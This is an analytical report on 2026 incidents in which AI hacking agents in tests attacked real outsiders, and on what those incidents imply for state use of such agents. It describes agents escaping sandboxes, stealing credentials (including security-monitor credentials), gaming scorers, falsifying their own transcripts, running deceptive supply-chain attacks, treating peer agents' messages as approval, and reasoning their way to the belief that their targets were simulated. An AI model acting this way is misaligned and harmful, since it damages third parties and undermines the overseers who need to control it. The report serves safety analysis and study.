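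Hugging Face said the only customer content the agents accessed was five datasets that appeared to be related to hacking tests, according to IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI After Rogue AI Agents Hacked Hugging Face*. The agents also took over an application belonging to a customer of Modal, a cloud company, and launched attacks from it. They kept stolen credentials and attack tools in someone's account at another service, which OpenAI does not name. In effect, they had built a relay on third parties' computers that OpenAI could not filter.

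Hugging Face disclosed the intrusion on 16 July without knowing that OpenAI's agents were responsible. OpenAI contacted the company the next day, as a customer, to find out whether the attack had affected its data. OpenAI did not yet know that its own agents had been on the internet for over a week.

### The damage inside OpenAI

OpenAI found out because of an alert about its own systems. It describes the attack on those systems as separate from the events that led to the break-in at Hugging Face, though the agents exploited the same store in both.

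On 9 July an agent replaced a trusted component in the store with a version it controlled. It did this so that the software it had been told to break into would load the replacement, and the agent would gain control without solving the task. The swap succeeded, but OpenAI found no evidence that any machine ran the replacement. On 13 July agents stole the key that the store used to sign administrator credentials, which let them create their own.

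The worst damage came on 19 July, when agents broke out of the store's container onto the machine underneath and moved through the connected network. They gained administrator access to a cluster (a group of machines managed together) that supported OpenAI's sandboxes. They also read 956 stored secrets, including credentials for the sensors of OpenAI's security monitoring tool. An intruder might be able to use those credentials to interfere with the tool meant to detect it. The agents also created new network entry points that could have exposed some internal systems to the internet.

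The monitoring tool raised its alert at 12:03 UTC. The agents read the secrets at 14:43 and took over the machine running the store at 15:59. At 17:34, an agent solved the hacking challenge it had been given. Responders began stopping the test at 17:37, more than five and a half hours after the alert. Detection had worked, but much of the damage happened between the alert and this first attempt to stop the agents.

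On the same day, in a separate run, a different OpenAI model found keys and code that earlier agents had left in a readable part of the store. It used them to become an administrator again without having to break in from scratch. The earlier agents did not need to leave a program running for this to work, so an operator that shuts down a misbehaving agent also has to find what it left behind and cancel every key it might have copied.

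OpenAI began containment in earnest on 20 July. In the first hours, staff removed 22 administrator accounts the agents had created, disabled 311 repositories in the store the agents had used for messages, and shut down six workloads they had started. OpenAI also blocked ExploitGym from running and cut the research containers off from the store. It began rebuilding the compromised cluster, a database, and storage systems. Deleting the known accounts would not have been enough, because an administrator can make changes almost anywhere.

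Finding every running copy of the model took time. By 23 July, staff reported that they had shut down all work using that family of research models, but they found and stopped another version on 29 July. A state that ran a model without its vendor would depend on the same kind of internal search.

OpenAI reports no effect on its customers' data or its products. Investigators connected the two incidents quickly once they had a reason to look. On 20 July they found Hugging Face credentials among the agents' files, and Hugging Face recognised two that it had already replaced. OpenAI made its role public the next day.

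### Why the operator's systems are exposed first

The computers around a sandboxed agent belong to its operator, so the agent has to start with them whether it is trying to reach the internet, another agent or a missing file. The first known attempt to break into OpenAI's store came two months before the intrusion at Hugging Face. Better barriers can make the operator's systems harder to enter, but those systems will still be the closest to the agent.

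Those systems also have to trust the agent's environment to some extent. The store gave every container a valid login and sent it packages on request. OpenAI's agents therefore started with a login, while an outside hacker would have had to steal one or find another way in. The machines used in the tests also trusted the store and loaded components from it, so an agent that controlled the store could try to change what those machines ran.

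The operator also has things that would help the agent with its task. At OpenAI, these included the software that the agents had to attack and the system that scored them. An intelligence service would hold stolen passwords, attack tools and reports on the target. Suppose an agent can't get into a foreign ministry, but another team in the same service already has a working password. Breaking into that team's files may be the easiest way to complete the mission, and the agent could try it without being hostile to its operator.

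This behaviour can also occur when agents haven't been asked to hack anything. Irregular's *Emergent Cyber Behavior* describes agents that were given ordinary office tasks in simulated company networks and attacked the systems they were working in.

Keeping credentials away from the agent reduces this risk, but a military agent still needs tools, intelligence and somewhere to store its results. Each service that provides these can become a target, as the package store did, and a stuck agent has more reason to attack a more useful service.

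### What the agents were trying to do

METR, an independent organisation that tests AI models, sent two investigators to OpenAI, where they worked with a researcher from another safety organisation, Redwood Research. Over six days, they studied more than 70,000 messages and files and about 1,300 transcripts of agents' work. They found that OpenAI had launched tens of thousands of agents, of which about 1,200 communicated through the main message board. About 700 of those took part in the attack on Hugging Face.

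Many of the agents that began looking for a way to cheat had impossible tasks. ExploitGym's 898 tasks included 198 that no OpenAI model had ever solved. These were 22 percent of all the tasks, but 93 percent of those that agents discussed on the message board. The agents rarely gave up, and those that spent longer reasoning were more likely to find the board.

METR found that the agents broke into Hugging Face mainly to learn how the test's automated scorer worked, so that they could fool it. Early reports had described them as stealing the test's answers. Within hours of starting the message board, agents had worked out how to produce the flag for any task. But they had read a public paper about ExploitGym and concluded that the scorer would also check how they had obtained the flag. OpenAI had never put that check into its version of the test, so the attack could not have improved their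 scores.

The agents also tried to falsify the records of their own work. METR found that about 7 percent of the transcripts it evaluated had been falsified in small ways, for instance by showing a different command from the one the agent had run. OpenAI says none of the attempts it observed altered the logs used by its graders or monitors. METR's finding is still a good reason to keep a separate log at the relay.

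Some agents recognised that they were going too far. Some refused to take part, and a few tried to stop the transfer of private data. One noted in its reasoning that its task did not authorise it to harm a real company, and it paused. Another agent then posted "GO" on the message board with a six-minute deadline, and the first agent treated this as permission. An approval gate is of little use if agents accept approval from each other, so in a state operation with many agents, permission should come through a channel that only authorised people can write to.

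METR did not investigate the damage to OpenAI's own network, so the public account of it comes almost entirely from OpenAI, which worked with the security company CrowdStrike. METR mostly studied the week from 7 to 13 July, and OpenAI could redact non-public information. The investigators had to rely heavily on AI to read the transcripts, and one of the AI agents they used had taken part in the hack, according to Axios' *AI's agent containment problem is getting harder* (2026). Ajeya Cotra, one of METR's investigators, told Axios that the investigators did not think this agent had deceived them but could not confirm it. The agents' own messages support the approximate numbers and the main motive well, but the finer divisions of the agents' activity are less certain.

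### The argument about bad construction

Many security specialists blame the sandbox. Horatau (2026), in *The Hugging Face Incident Is Not an AI Story*, calls it "just bad design" to put a shared component with network access within reach of every agent. He points out that designers of modern sandboxes, such as those in web browsers, assume that something will eventually get out and limit the damage it can do. Jason Keirstead, chief technology officer of LangGuard AI, told The Stack that the agents' access to the store was "entirely unnecessary", since they could have asked a person or a separate agent to place packages in a location they could only read from. He added that high-security tests commonly use a one-way transfer device.

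The academic researchers Woodward and Rogoyski (2026) similarly argue, in *Sovereign by necessity?*, that talk of a "rogue" AI shifts responsibility away from the people who disabled the safeguards and failed to isolate the test. They write that the models did what they had been told to do, and that nobody had reliably enforced any limits. This goes too far, since some of the agents recognised that Hugging Face was outside their task and attacked it anyway. In Scientific American's *The real danger in OpenAI's Hugging Face hack*, Marius Hobbhahn, who runs the AI safety organisation Apollo Research, said that hacking another company was clearly not an acceptable way to complete the task, though he did not think the model had developed malicious goals of its own. The operator can be at fault for failing to isolate the test even if the agent also behaved badly.

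Cotra thinks relying on better sandboxes alone is a "losing battle". An operator can harden its sandbox, but in six months its agents will be much more capable, and if they are still determined to cheat, they will look for the remaining holes. She wants developers to agree on standards for training models that are not motivated to cheat.

OpenAI was aware of the danger. On 1 July its engineer Abhishek Bhardwaj gave a public talk about protecting sandboxes from overzealous models, in which he recommended small virtual machines that separate each agent from the computer underneath. The Stack concluded from OpenAI's first statements that the sandboxes' design was not the problem and that the store had provided an unguarded way out. The technical report casts some doubt on that conclusion, because two agents took control of the virtual machine around their containers. OpenAI began requiring the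 small virtual machines for all its research containers only after the incident.

The record supports the critics on most of what happened in this test. The shared login, the lack of separation between agents and the decision to continue on 27 June were avoidable. OpenAI also had software that monitors models' written reasoning, but did not use it on these tests. OpenAI estimates that the current version of this software would have alerted staff more than a day before the intrusion at Hugging Face. That estimate benefits from hindsight, because OpenAI improved the software using what it learned from the incident. An alert would also have helped only if staff had stopped the run.

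There is also good evidence for Cotra's view. OpenAI said it had tested and validated the sandbox, but the agents got through it using previously unknown flaws. When OpenAI repaired the store, the agents found new flaws almost at once. An operator who fixes each flaw only after an agent has used it will always be too late to prevent the breach. But all of these flaws were in or around one complicated program, so they are much weaker evidence about a simple outlet, such as a read-only collection of packages with no route back to the internet.

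Keirstead's design would probably have prevented this escape, but it would have been less convenient, because an agent that needed an unexpected package would have to wait for a person or another AI agent to fetch it. These requests would still give the agent a connection to the outside, though a much narrower one. If an AI agent with internet access handled them, the first agent could try to manipulate it through what it asked for. A person handling them would have to judge requests from an agent that might have a reason to mislead them.

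A hacking test can run without any connection to outside networks, as DARPA's contest did. Joshua Saxe, a security entrepreneur, told Scientific American that OpenAI probably should have found a way to air-gap its test, though he did not know the details of the setup. Experts interviewed for Alspach's *Frontier AI Testing Needs Stronger Isolation After OpenAI Hugging Face Hack* also thought air-gapped tests might become essential. For tests, then, bad construction is the better explanation for a breakout. A live operation cannot be air-gapped, so Cotra's warning applies more strongly to it.

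### OpenAI's changes and what they cost

OpenAI removed the package store from its research containers and, at first, blocked all their outgoing network traffic. Its longer-term plan puts high-risk agents in virtual machines with two independent layers of network controls, so that if one layer fails, the other should still contain the agent. High-risk work can no longer access the internet, directly or through another service, except for a store of cached web material that some jobs need. Other research can still request live pages through an intermediary service if OpenAI approves the case.

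OpenAI kept a connection to the outside after the incident, presumably because some research is not worth doing without outside material, but it restricted the connection further and added more safeguards. OpenAI has strong reasons to avoid a second incident, so if it still needs exceptions to isolation, a military command under pressure to get results will probably need them too.

OpenAI also now monitors the reasoning and actions of its more capable models whenever they use tools in training or tests. If staff cannot show within 30 minutes that one of the most serious alerts is false, they are expected to pause the activity. These measures address a failure that stronger isolation could not fix, since on 27 June people saw the agents using the store to move through the network and let them continue.

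Better instructions may also help. In a preliminary experiment, OpenAI found that its models' rate of attacking systems outside the task could fall more than a hundredfold when the models ran with the instructions and harness from its commercial products. A state's harness would be different, though. A hundredfold reduction would also be less reassuring with tens of thousands of agents, because it might still leave seven attackers where there would have been 700, and a single agent's note was enough to start the message board at OpenAI.

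The changes caused what OpenAI described as "significant cost and delays to frontier research". The company paused some training of its latest models and moved staff to security and safety. In late August its largest planned training run was still on hold, and some research could not resume without further upgrades. Slower testing mostly means lost time and money for a developer, but a similar delay could make an intelligence service miss its chance to get into a network.

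The new controls may also have failed in September. California's attorney general sued OpenAI on 16 November, alleging inadequate safeguards and more than 80 incidents in which the company lost control of agents during testing. According to IBTimes UK, the complaint alleges that an agent escaped its sandbox on 20 September and contacted an outside chatbot. OpenAI allegedly noticed within minutes, but the run continued for two more hours before people intervened. No court has tested these claims.

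### How a state operation would differ

OpenAI could treat any contact with the internet during ExploitGym as a sign that something had gone wrong. A state would lack that clear signal because its agents are supposed to contact outside computers. OpenAI staff faced a simpler version of this problem on 27 June, when the suspicious activity turned out to come from a hacking test.

A state might prepare better. It could give each agent a clear scope, have trained staff watch it, and keep operations separate so that their agents cannot exchange messages. It would also have fewer agents if each one needed human approval, because approvals take people's time. But it would want models that are persistent and willing to break into systems, two of the qualities that made OpenAI's agents dangerous.

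A state would also give its agents impossible tasks without knowing it. ExploitGym contained tasks with no valid solution because its makers could not always tell whether a weakness could be exploited. An intelligence officer knows even less about whether an agent can get into a particular foreign network. A stuck agent should report failure, and OpenAI is now training its models to stop safely when this happens. A state would have to reward its agents for giving up at the right moment, but it would also want them to keep trying against a well-defended target.

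An offensive operation is also harder to stop than a test. When OpenAI shut down ExploitGym, it lost some test results. A state that stops an operation may lose access that took months to obtain, and the tools it leaves on the target's machines may reveal what it was doing. A commander who sees an ambiguous alert would therefore have a stronger reason than OpenAI's staff did to let the agent continue.

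OpenAI and Hugging Face could also compare stolen credentials and work out within a day that they were probably investigating the same incident. If a state's agent broke into the wrong company, that company might not know whom to call. An intelligence service that recognised its own agent in the news could help only by revealing a secret operation.

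## Government and company tests in which agents attacked real outsiders

OpenAI's agents had to break out of a sandbox before they could attack anyone else. In several other tests in 2026, the agents already had internet access, and only their instructions, or their beliefs about where they were, kept them within scope. A state's agent would be in the same position once its operator let it out of isolation.

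### The UK institute's live-internet runs

Between 25 and 28 July 2026, AISI ran a hacking exercise 122 times with seven models to compare a new cyber range with an older one. The agents had to break into three connected simulated networks and retrieve a flag. According to AISI's *Incident Report*, the institute gave them open internet access so that they could download tools, as a human attacker would. It also switched off the developers' filters against hacking. OpenAI (2026) stated that the instructions listed the networks the agents could attack and several systems they could not. The instructions did not specify what the agents could do on the internet.

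In ten of the runs, agents took a total of 19 actions against real people and organisations. Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 of these, in nine of its 43 runs, and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took two, in one of its 35 runs. The other five models took none in their 44 runs.

The worst case was an attempted supply-chain attack, which means corrupting software that the target will later install. Mythos 5 searched GitHub, a website where programmers share code, and found a project that it wrongly thought was connected to the range. It proposed a change that contained malicious code. The project's maintainer had to approve the change, so the agent invented people to vouch for it. When someone warned publicly that the change contained malware, the agent denied it. It then waited a few minutes before posting a supposedly independent review from a second account, so that the two posts would not look coordinated.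 It also edited its earlier posts to look harmless and sent malicious files to real people. A timeline from AISI's technical report, reproduced by the software developer Simon Willison (2026), shows that this went on for more than a day.

The maintainer refused the change. A member of the public who was suspicious of the code opened it in an isolated environment, which the agent could then briefly access. AISI found no evidence of real-world harm, but acknowledged that in several cases harm was only narrowly avoided and that this depended on people being alert.

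One agent left public messages on GitHub that offered to work with other agents on the same challenge and explained how to reuse its accounts. Later agents found and followed these messages. GPT-5.6 Sol also used an access code that another developer's agent had left in public. OpenAI's agents had needed a shared package store to exchange notes, but agents with internet access can do so on any public website, even if their operator runs each one in a separate sandbox.

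No agent tried to break out of AISI's sandbox or attack AISI's own systems. Unlike OpenAI's agents, AISI's agents already had internet access, so most of the risk fell on third parties.

AISI noticed the problem on the morning of 28 July, when its general security monitoring flagged data leaving through Tor, a network that hides where traffic comes from. The agent was using Tor to get around restrictions on GitHub. Within about an hour, AISI had stopped every run and isolated the machines, a much faster response than OpenAI's. But some of the unsanctioned activity dated back to 25 July, and nobody had been watching the agents as they worked.

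AISI had reason to expect trouble before the runs began. Four days earlier, it had reported that every model it had tested sometimes cheated in hacking tests by taking a prohibited or out-of-scope action. GPT-5.6 Sol had tried to cheat in 12.6 percent of tests, according to Axios' *AI's alarming new skill* (2026). On the day of AISI's report, OpenAI disclosed its role in the Hugging Face attack. AISI later admitted that it had accepted the risk of open internet access with earlier models and had not reconsidered quickly enough as models improved. Willison found the result "entirely unsurprising" given the open connection and the missing filters.

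Mistakes in the instructions also contributed. In a number of runs, they led the agent to believe it had to go beyond the task's scope to solve it. These mistakes don't explain every attack, because some agents had everything they needed for the intended solution and still attacked outsiders.

AISI now requires a specific reason before it gives agents internet access in a test, and it is adding controls on what they can reach. It is also introducing checks that each task has a solution and monitoring that can block out-of-scope actions during a run. A state could copy most of these changes for its own tests, but in a live operation it would have to leave its agents connected to the internet.

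### The September simulation

AISI then built a test to measure how often models attack outsiders when they think they can. *Evaluating Whether GPT-6 Astra Performs Unsanctioned Supply-Chain Attacks* (Souly, Fronsdal and colleagues, 2026) describes 100 imaginary scenarios in which an agent has a difficult hacking task, earlier attempts at it have failed, and the agent seems to have internet access by accident. Another AI model simulates the network, websites and people, so the agent cannot reach anything real.

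GPT-6 Astra tried to deliver malicious code to an outside software project in 29.2 percent of runs, compared with 6.3 percent for GPT-5.6 Sol and none for GPT-5.5, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra ran supply chain attacks despite being told not to* (2026). AISI had again switched off the filters that would probably have blocked much of this activity. Part of the difference between the models may come from skill, since a model has to complete several steps, such as creating a false identity, before it can deliver any code, and some runs ended while the agent was stuck on an earlier step.

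Astra acted against outsiders much less often when its instructions were clearer. In the ten scenarios that had most often led it to misbehave, it did so in 26 of 50 runs under the original instructions, which listed the networks in scope but did not explicitly say that everything else was off limits. When AISI added the line "Anything not listed as in scope is out of scope", the count fell to 4 of 49. A state should include such a line, but it also needs a safeguard that works when the model ignores it.

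Souly and colleagues found that Astra sometimes classified a target as out of scope and attacked it anyway, so not all of its attacks came from misunderstanding its scope. Its reasons included that the attack was designed to be harmless, that nobody had explicitly forbidden it, and that no other route was left.

In the same ten scenarios, Astra also asked for permission to take a specific action in 82 percent of runs, which the two older models never did. Each time, it received an automatic reply telling it to proceed using its best judgement. In 44 percent of runs it treated this as permission, sometimes after noting in its reasoning that the message was probably automatic. Asking for permission makes an agent safer only if a person answers. If an operator's harness sends a standard reply when nobody is on duty, the agent may mistake it for approval, so the harness should make the agent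 wait instead.

OpenAI's own testing ranked the models in the opposite order. Without the safeguards OpenAI uses in its products, GPT-5.6 Sol went beyond its authorised target in 48 percent of cases and Astra in none, according to OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra*. The company had designed that test around what it learned from the Hugging Face incident, using hard or impossible tasks. The security company Socket complained in *GPT-6 Astra Attempts Supply Chain Attacks Against Open Source Maintainers in Testing* that the launch announcement left out the independent findings, although OpenAI's accompanying technical document included them.

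Both results could be right, because a developer can train one kind of misbehaviour out of a model without affecting another. But a state trying to choose the model most likely to stay within scope would get opposite answers from two careful tests, and neither test involved an agent authorised to attack anyone on the real internet.

The main doubt about AISI's figures is that Astra may have recognised the simulation. A model that believes nobody can get hurt may behave worse than it would in the real world. Souly and colleagues think this may explain some of the attacks but still consider the behaviour concerning. Their concern seems justified, because a few weeks earlier Mythos 5 had attacked real people while claiming they were simulated.

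### Three companies that were supposed to be fictional

Anthropic found the same confusion in its own tests. After OpenAI's disclosure in July, it reviewed 141,006 runs of hacking tests and found six in which Claude models had broken into a total of three real organisations. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) explains that the agents were working in an environment run by Irregular, a security company. Their instructions said that everything was simulated and that they had no internet access, but they did have access because of a misunderstanding between the two companies.

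The agents therefore reached the internet without needing to escape. They were looking for a flag, as instructed, and nothing in their instructions limited where they could look.

In four runs, Claude Opus 4.7 could not reach its fictional target but found a real company whose web address matched the target's name. It broke in, took credentials and gained access to several hundred rows of the company's data. In all four runs it eventually recognised that the company's system was real but did not stop, and in two of them it reasoned that the company must be part of the exercise.

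Mythos 5 expected the fictional company to install a malicious package, so it published one on PyPI, the public repository for Python software. The package was available for about an hour, and 15 real systems ran it. One belonged to a security company that Mythos 5 had not previously encountered. The agent received credentials from that system and used them to go further into the company's network.

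Early in the run, Mythos 5 had reasoned that publishing the package would be a real attack if it was on the real internet, and that this would be "NOT okay". It then persuaded itself that it was in a simulation, partly because the computers gave the year as 2026, which it took as a sign of staging. Any deployed model is used after its training data ends, so a state's agent could find the same false evidence on every computer it entered.

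In the remaining case, an unreleased research model scanned about 9,000 internet targets and broke into one company's application. It later noticed that the application belonged to an account with no link to the exercise, concluded that the target was real, and stopped. Because this was the newest of the three models, Anthropic sees a possible sign of progress, but it cautions that three isolated incidents are not a controlled comparison.

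Anthropic had contacted two of the organisations by late July, and neither had noticed the intrusion. Some of the activity dated back to April. The agents used basic methods, such as trying weak passwords, so the damage did not require exceptional hacking skill.

Other developers had similar accidents. Irregular told OpenAI on 29 July that one of OpenAI's models had also attacked a real website whose name matched a fictional target's, and had used stolen credentials to operate the site. The model had also been told it was offline. Scientific American's *AI agents went rogue again* reports Meta's disclosure that a testing error had connected one of its models to the internet and that the model had then exploited a weakness at another company.

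A name is a poor way to identify a target. In Anthropic's first case, the real company's only link to the test was its web address, which a test designer later invented independently. A state would normally give its agent network addresses as well as names, and a relay that checks those addresses would prevent this mistake, at least until the agent first breaks into a system.

### Telling the model that the target is real

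Anthropic considers its incidents closer to an operational failure than to an alignment failure, meaning a failure to get a model to do what its developers want. On this view, correct information would have prevented most of the harm. AISI tested a similar claim in a follow-up to its July incident.

*Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026) reports an experiment that starts at the point where Mythos 5 was about to submit its malicious change. Agents on long tasks work from summaries of what they have done so far. The researchers inserted up to 16 pieces of information into Mythos 5's summary, suggesting or stating that the maintainer was a real person unconnected with the test and that the agent was on the real internet. They then let the agent continue in a simulation. In separate trials, they asked it whether the attack would harm a real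 person.

After about four additions, Mythos 5 answered more often than not that the attack was harmful and out of scope. But it still attacked in every trial, even with all 16 additions. The researchers then added a section to the summary explicitly instructing it not to attack, and it still did so in 3 of 25 trials.

The explicit prohibition stopped most of the attacks, after giving the agents the facts had stopped none. This is consistent with the effect of the extra line in the September simulation. Agents seem to respond better to a clear order than to information from which they should infer one. That is useful to an operator, but an operator can only forbid what it has thought of, or forbid everything except what is on a list and trust the agent to recognise what the list covers.

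The results also cast doubt on interviews as a way to test an agent. An agent that tells its operator before a mission that it would not attack a hospital's network might still do so. Six of the seven models in this part of the study frequently attacked in circumstances where they said, when asked, that doing so would harm real people. Järviniemi and colleagues suggest that a model's training may carry over better to direct questions than to long, difficult tasks. The exception, Claude Opus 5.5, never attacked in these trials, perhaps partly because it more often suspected that it was in an alignment test.

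Depending on the model, agents explicitly reasoned about harm to real people or systems in only 11 to 57 percent of the runs that ended in an attack. When Mythos 5 did consider harm, it often relied on bad arguments. For example, it inferred that the maintainer must be an AI because the project included a file of instructions for an AI coding tool, although many human programmers use such tools. The researchers listed 15 kinds of clearly invalid argument, all of which supported the conclusion that the maintainer was simulated. Random mistakes would have supported both conclusions, so the researchers describe this as motivated reasoning.

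Motivated reasoning would be harder to fix than an honest mistake about the environment, and it also makes an agent harder to monitor. If the agent writes in its reasoning that the target is simulated, a monitor may accept the attack as part of the exercise. According to Järviniemi and colleagues, Anthropic had found that one of its monitors would probably have missed Mythos 5's attack through PyPI for this reason. A monitor for a hacking agent should therefore check the target's identity against a source other than the agent's reasoning.

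These trials were simulations, so a model would have been right to doubt the edited summary. The researchers left GPT-6 Astra out of this part of the study because it recognised the simulation too often. For Mythos 5, though, the evidence also includes what it did to a real maintainer in July.

### From practice ranges to live networks

A state that trains its agents on cyber ranges and then sends them against live networks could build this confusion into them. On most ranges, every machine the agent can reach is part of the exercise, so checking who owns a machine wastes time and earns no reward. After thousands of such exercises, the agent may well have learned to treat any machine it can reach as a target.

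Companies that deploy hacking agents have run into this problem. Peña, a practitioner quoted in Axios' *AI agents have a history of escaping tests* (2026), said his team had to add rules of engagement and stop its agent from constantly looking for flags. He said that on a real network, the agent will find a database instead. In one basic exercise, an agent tried to break out of its virtual machine because the flag might be on the host computer.

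Making the range more realistic doesn't solve this. Anthropic points out that ranges commonly include realistic details, so an agent cannot conclude from a convincing company website that the company exists. The more closely a state's range resembles an adversary's network, the harder it is for an agent to tell which one it is on by looking around. If exercises also open with a made-up briefing that describes the target as real, the agent will learn little from the same description when it is true.

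In the best behaviour seen in Anthropic's incidents, the research model stopped because it had identified its target as real. A state could not use an agent that did this, because it would stop at the first machine in a live operation. The state needs an agent that attacks real systems but can distinguish its targets from everybody else's systems. That is a finer judgement, and it depends on facts that the agent may have to discover for itself. Training the agent to overcome its reluctance to attack real systems might also weaken the reluctance that protects bystanders.

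A state could be tempted to overcome the agent's reluctance by telling it that the operation was an exercise, much as GTG-1002 got past Claude's refusals by falsely claiming to be doing defensive testing. The state would then be deliberately recreating the conditions of Anthropic's accident. The agent would have no reason to spare a hospital that it believed was simulated.

A better approach is to add simulated bystanders to the range, such as a charity or hospital that the agent can reach but has no permission to touch, and lower the agent's score whenever it enters one. The designers could also include tasks that nobody can solve without entering a bystander's systems, and reward the agent for reporting failure. AISI's September test already has much of this structure and is probably easy to extend, because an AI model simulates the network. But capable models notice when a simulation is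 badly made, so an agent could learn to leave bystanders alone in exercises, where it expects someone to check, without learning to do so elsewhere.

### Martin's distinction and planned state use

Ciaran Martin, the founding chief executive of the NCSC, objected to people lumping these incidents together. He told Scientific American that OpenAI's agents had found a way out of containment, that Anthropic and Meta had connected theirs by accident, and that AISI had done so on purpose. In his view, nobody was monitoring the agents in any of these cases.

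These cases call for different remedies. A stronger sandbox might have contained OpenAI's agents. Anthropic needed to check its connections before the tests began, and a correct description of the environment might also have helped. These measures would have made little difference to AISI, which knew about the connection and wanted it. AISI's remaining protections were the agents' instructions, the agents' judgement, and whatever monitoring was in place.

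In *Control. Ownership. Perspective*, Martin argues that all the incidents arose in highly artificial tests, in which the developers and AISI had removed the normal safety features to measure what the models could do. He thinks such conditions are "not likely to be replicated in the real world; not yet anyway". The damage was negligible, and he finds it much more worrying that Iran apparently came close to disrupting water supplies in Minnesota in an attack that had nothing to do with AI.

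This argument is reasonable for ordinary users, because a business that rents a model gets it with the filters on and rarely asks it to break into anything. AISI also saw no clear sign of similar activity outside tests. In September, Australia's prime minister confirmed that an OpenAI agent had broken into a government portal for health statistics, but Help Net Security also lists that case as a testing incident.

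A state's hacking agent is an exception, because an offensive operation calls for nearly all the conditions that Martin considered artificial. The operator has to remove or loosen the filters, which would otherwise block the operation. It deliberately gives the agent a network connection, and some of the targets will be too hard for the agent. If the operator wants speed, it will also let the agent work for long periods without asking anyone. AISI's July runs therefore resemble state use more closely than OpenAI's escape does. An agent whose operator has told it the truth may be less likely to adopt the convenient belief that everyone is simulated, but Mythos 5 had that information when it attacked.

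The incidents also support the view of Melanie Mitchell, a professor at the Santa Fe Institute, who told Scientific American that the more immediate danger comes from people who deliberately give capable agents the access to cause harm. In the same article, Marius Hobbhahn of Apollo Research stressed that several developers' models had behaved this way even though preventing it was worth billions of dollars to the companies. A state that deliberately gives an agent access is responsible for that decision and cannot assume that its supplier has solved the problem.

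Martin proposes running no test without live monitoring and a way to stop the agent. A state could and should adopt this rule for operations, but the monitoring would be harder. AISI's alarm went off because an agent was hiding the origin of its traffic, which a state's relay does all the time. False identities and misleading messages, which gave AISI's agent away to anyone who read its record, are ordinary methods of espionage. The monitor would have to notice that the agent was deceiving the wrong person, and the operator may know little more than the agent does about who that person is.

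Martin also argues that whoever owns an agent should answer for what it does. He borrows the idea from Jack Watling, a military analyst at the Royal United Services Institute in London, who holds that a commander who kills civilians is equally responsible whether he uses a bomb or a swarm of robots. Martin notes that Western governments applied much the same principle when they blamed North Korea for the damage from WannaCry and Russia for the damage from NotPetya, though neither country had probably intended it. By that standard, a state could not excuse its agent's attack on a foreign hospital by saying the agent had mistaken the hospital for part of an exercise.

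## Two US Army programmes for AI hacking agents

By Martin's standard, US Army Cyber Command, which runs the Army's defensive and offensive operations in computer networks, would have to answer for anything its AI agents did. In 2026 it worked on two programmes with opposite approaches to controlling such agents. People check Task Force Lexington's agents every day. ECHOTRIBBLE is a plan for an agent that would work inside an adversary's network with very little supervision.

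### Task Force Lexington

As recently as August 2025, the command's AI for simulated attacks only gave advice. FedTech's *TechNet Augusta* (2025) describes GHOSTCREW, a tool that predicted lines of attack for the command's red teams, who made the final decision. The command expected to give AI more independence slowly, and the U.S. Army's *Forging the Future* describes a roadmap for introducing semi-autonomous agents by 2033.

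The work sped up considerably after the command set up Task Force Lexington in April 2026. Within about 45 days, its eight to ten members had built and trained agents that followed human workflows, according to DefenseScoop's *Army cyber chief reveals AI task force building agents to ‘hunt’*. Each agent has a defined job, such as data engineer or exploitation analyst, someone who works out how to get into a target's network. By August, 17 teams of agents were searching the Defense Department's network every day, and other agents were playing the attackers in exercises. Lieutenant General Christopher Eubank, who heads the command, said it had avoided the leading commercial models, partly because of their cost.

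The agents start in a sandbox. The Vanguard USA's *Army Cyber Command maps a cyber protection team of AI agents* reports that they later move to the Army's part of the department's network, where people oversee them and retrain them after mistakes. Each team of agents checks in with a human team every day. According to Ceder, a reporter at Military Times, a governance board inside the command decides which tasks an agent may do unsupervised. On 12 October, Eubank said that a human was still in the loop for all of the work.

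He also said that an agent could do in two days what took an analytics support officer six months. This is his own comparison, and its value depends on how good the agent's work was. If it is right, each daily check has to cover three months of a person's work. The checkers could read only a small sample, or they would need another AI to help.

Eubank says the command uses AI to secure, defend and attack networks, but the daily work he describes takes place on the Army's own network. Agents with intrusion skills therefore operate among the Army's own systems, where a mistake would harm the Army first. The Army is also best able to deal with a mistake there, because it owns the machines, can read their logs and can disconnect them. It would have none of these advantages on an adversary's network, so an agent's good behaviour on the Army's network is only modest evidence of how it would behave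 on an adversary's.

### What a clean record shows

Eubank said in October that none of the agents had "strayed to this point". He credited a tight framework that treats each agent like a new human operator and lets it do only basic things. The Vanguard USA also quotes him asking how the command could "incrementally reduce the guardrails over time".

A record without failures puts an upper limit on the likely failure rate. Suppose each of the 17 teams had completed one mission a day for eight weeks, or 952 missions in total, without a failure. If the missions were independent and equally likely to fail, the command could be 95 percent confident that the true failure rate was below about one in 300. A force running 1,000 missions a day could still have about three failures daily at that rate.

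The calculation holds only while conditions stay the same, and loosening the limits changes them. An agent that cannot reach a hospital's network will never break into it, even if it would do so given access. Eubank attributed the clean record to the framework, so the record is mainly evidence that the framework works. It provides little evidence about the agents' judgement, which the command would have to rely on more as it removed limits.

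An agent's record of good behaviour also becomes weaker evidence when the agent is retrained or given a new model, because the agent in use is not quite the same as the one observed. AISI made a mistake of this kind when it kept giving agents open internet access as models improved. If the command switches to a leading commercial model, months of good behaviour by a weaker one should count for very little.

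The type of work also affects how likely an agent is to cheat. At OpenAI, the agents that looked for ways to cheat mostly had impossible tasks. An agent that attacks a well-defended network will probably face the same pressure to cheat, while one that does routine analysis may never face it.

The command could learn more by counting how often the framework blocks an agent. An agent that never tried to leave its scope and one that tried 40 times and failed would both have a clean record, but only the first is a good candidate for looser limits. The command could also loosen one limit at a time inside the sandbox, give the agent a task with no solution and put a forbidden machine within its reach. After each retraining, the command could restore the old limits until the new version had passed the same tests. It may already do some of this.

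Even a careful series of tests would not show how the agents cope with an adversary who waits before attacking. Brian Hermann, an official at the Defense Information Systems Agency, which runs much of the Pentagon's network, favours a similar step-by-step approach for defensive AI. People would approve each response rule the AI wrote, and later some rules would take effect immediately. But he warns in MeriTalk's *DISA Cyber Chief Sees AI Taking Over Up to 80%* that adversaries could hijack or poison such systems. An adversary who could do this would have good reason to wait until the agents had more power.

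### What is known about ECHOTRIBBLE

Four days before Eubank said that all work had a human in the loop, his command had picked a company's bid to build ECHOTRIBBLE, which is very different from the work he described. The investigative news site The Intercept reported on the programme on 19 October, using documents the Army had given to possible contractors. *US Army picks a bid for ECHOTRIBBLE* (Stanciuc, 2026) distinguishes the new information in those documents from what was already public.

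| What the Army asked for | Where it appears | What the operator would lose |
|---|---|---|
| "Minimal human oversight" | Public event page | Approval of individual steps |
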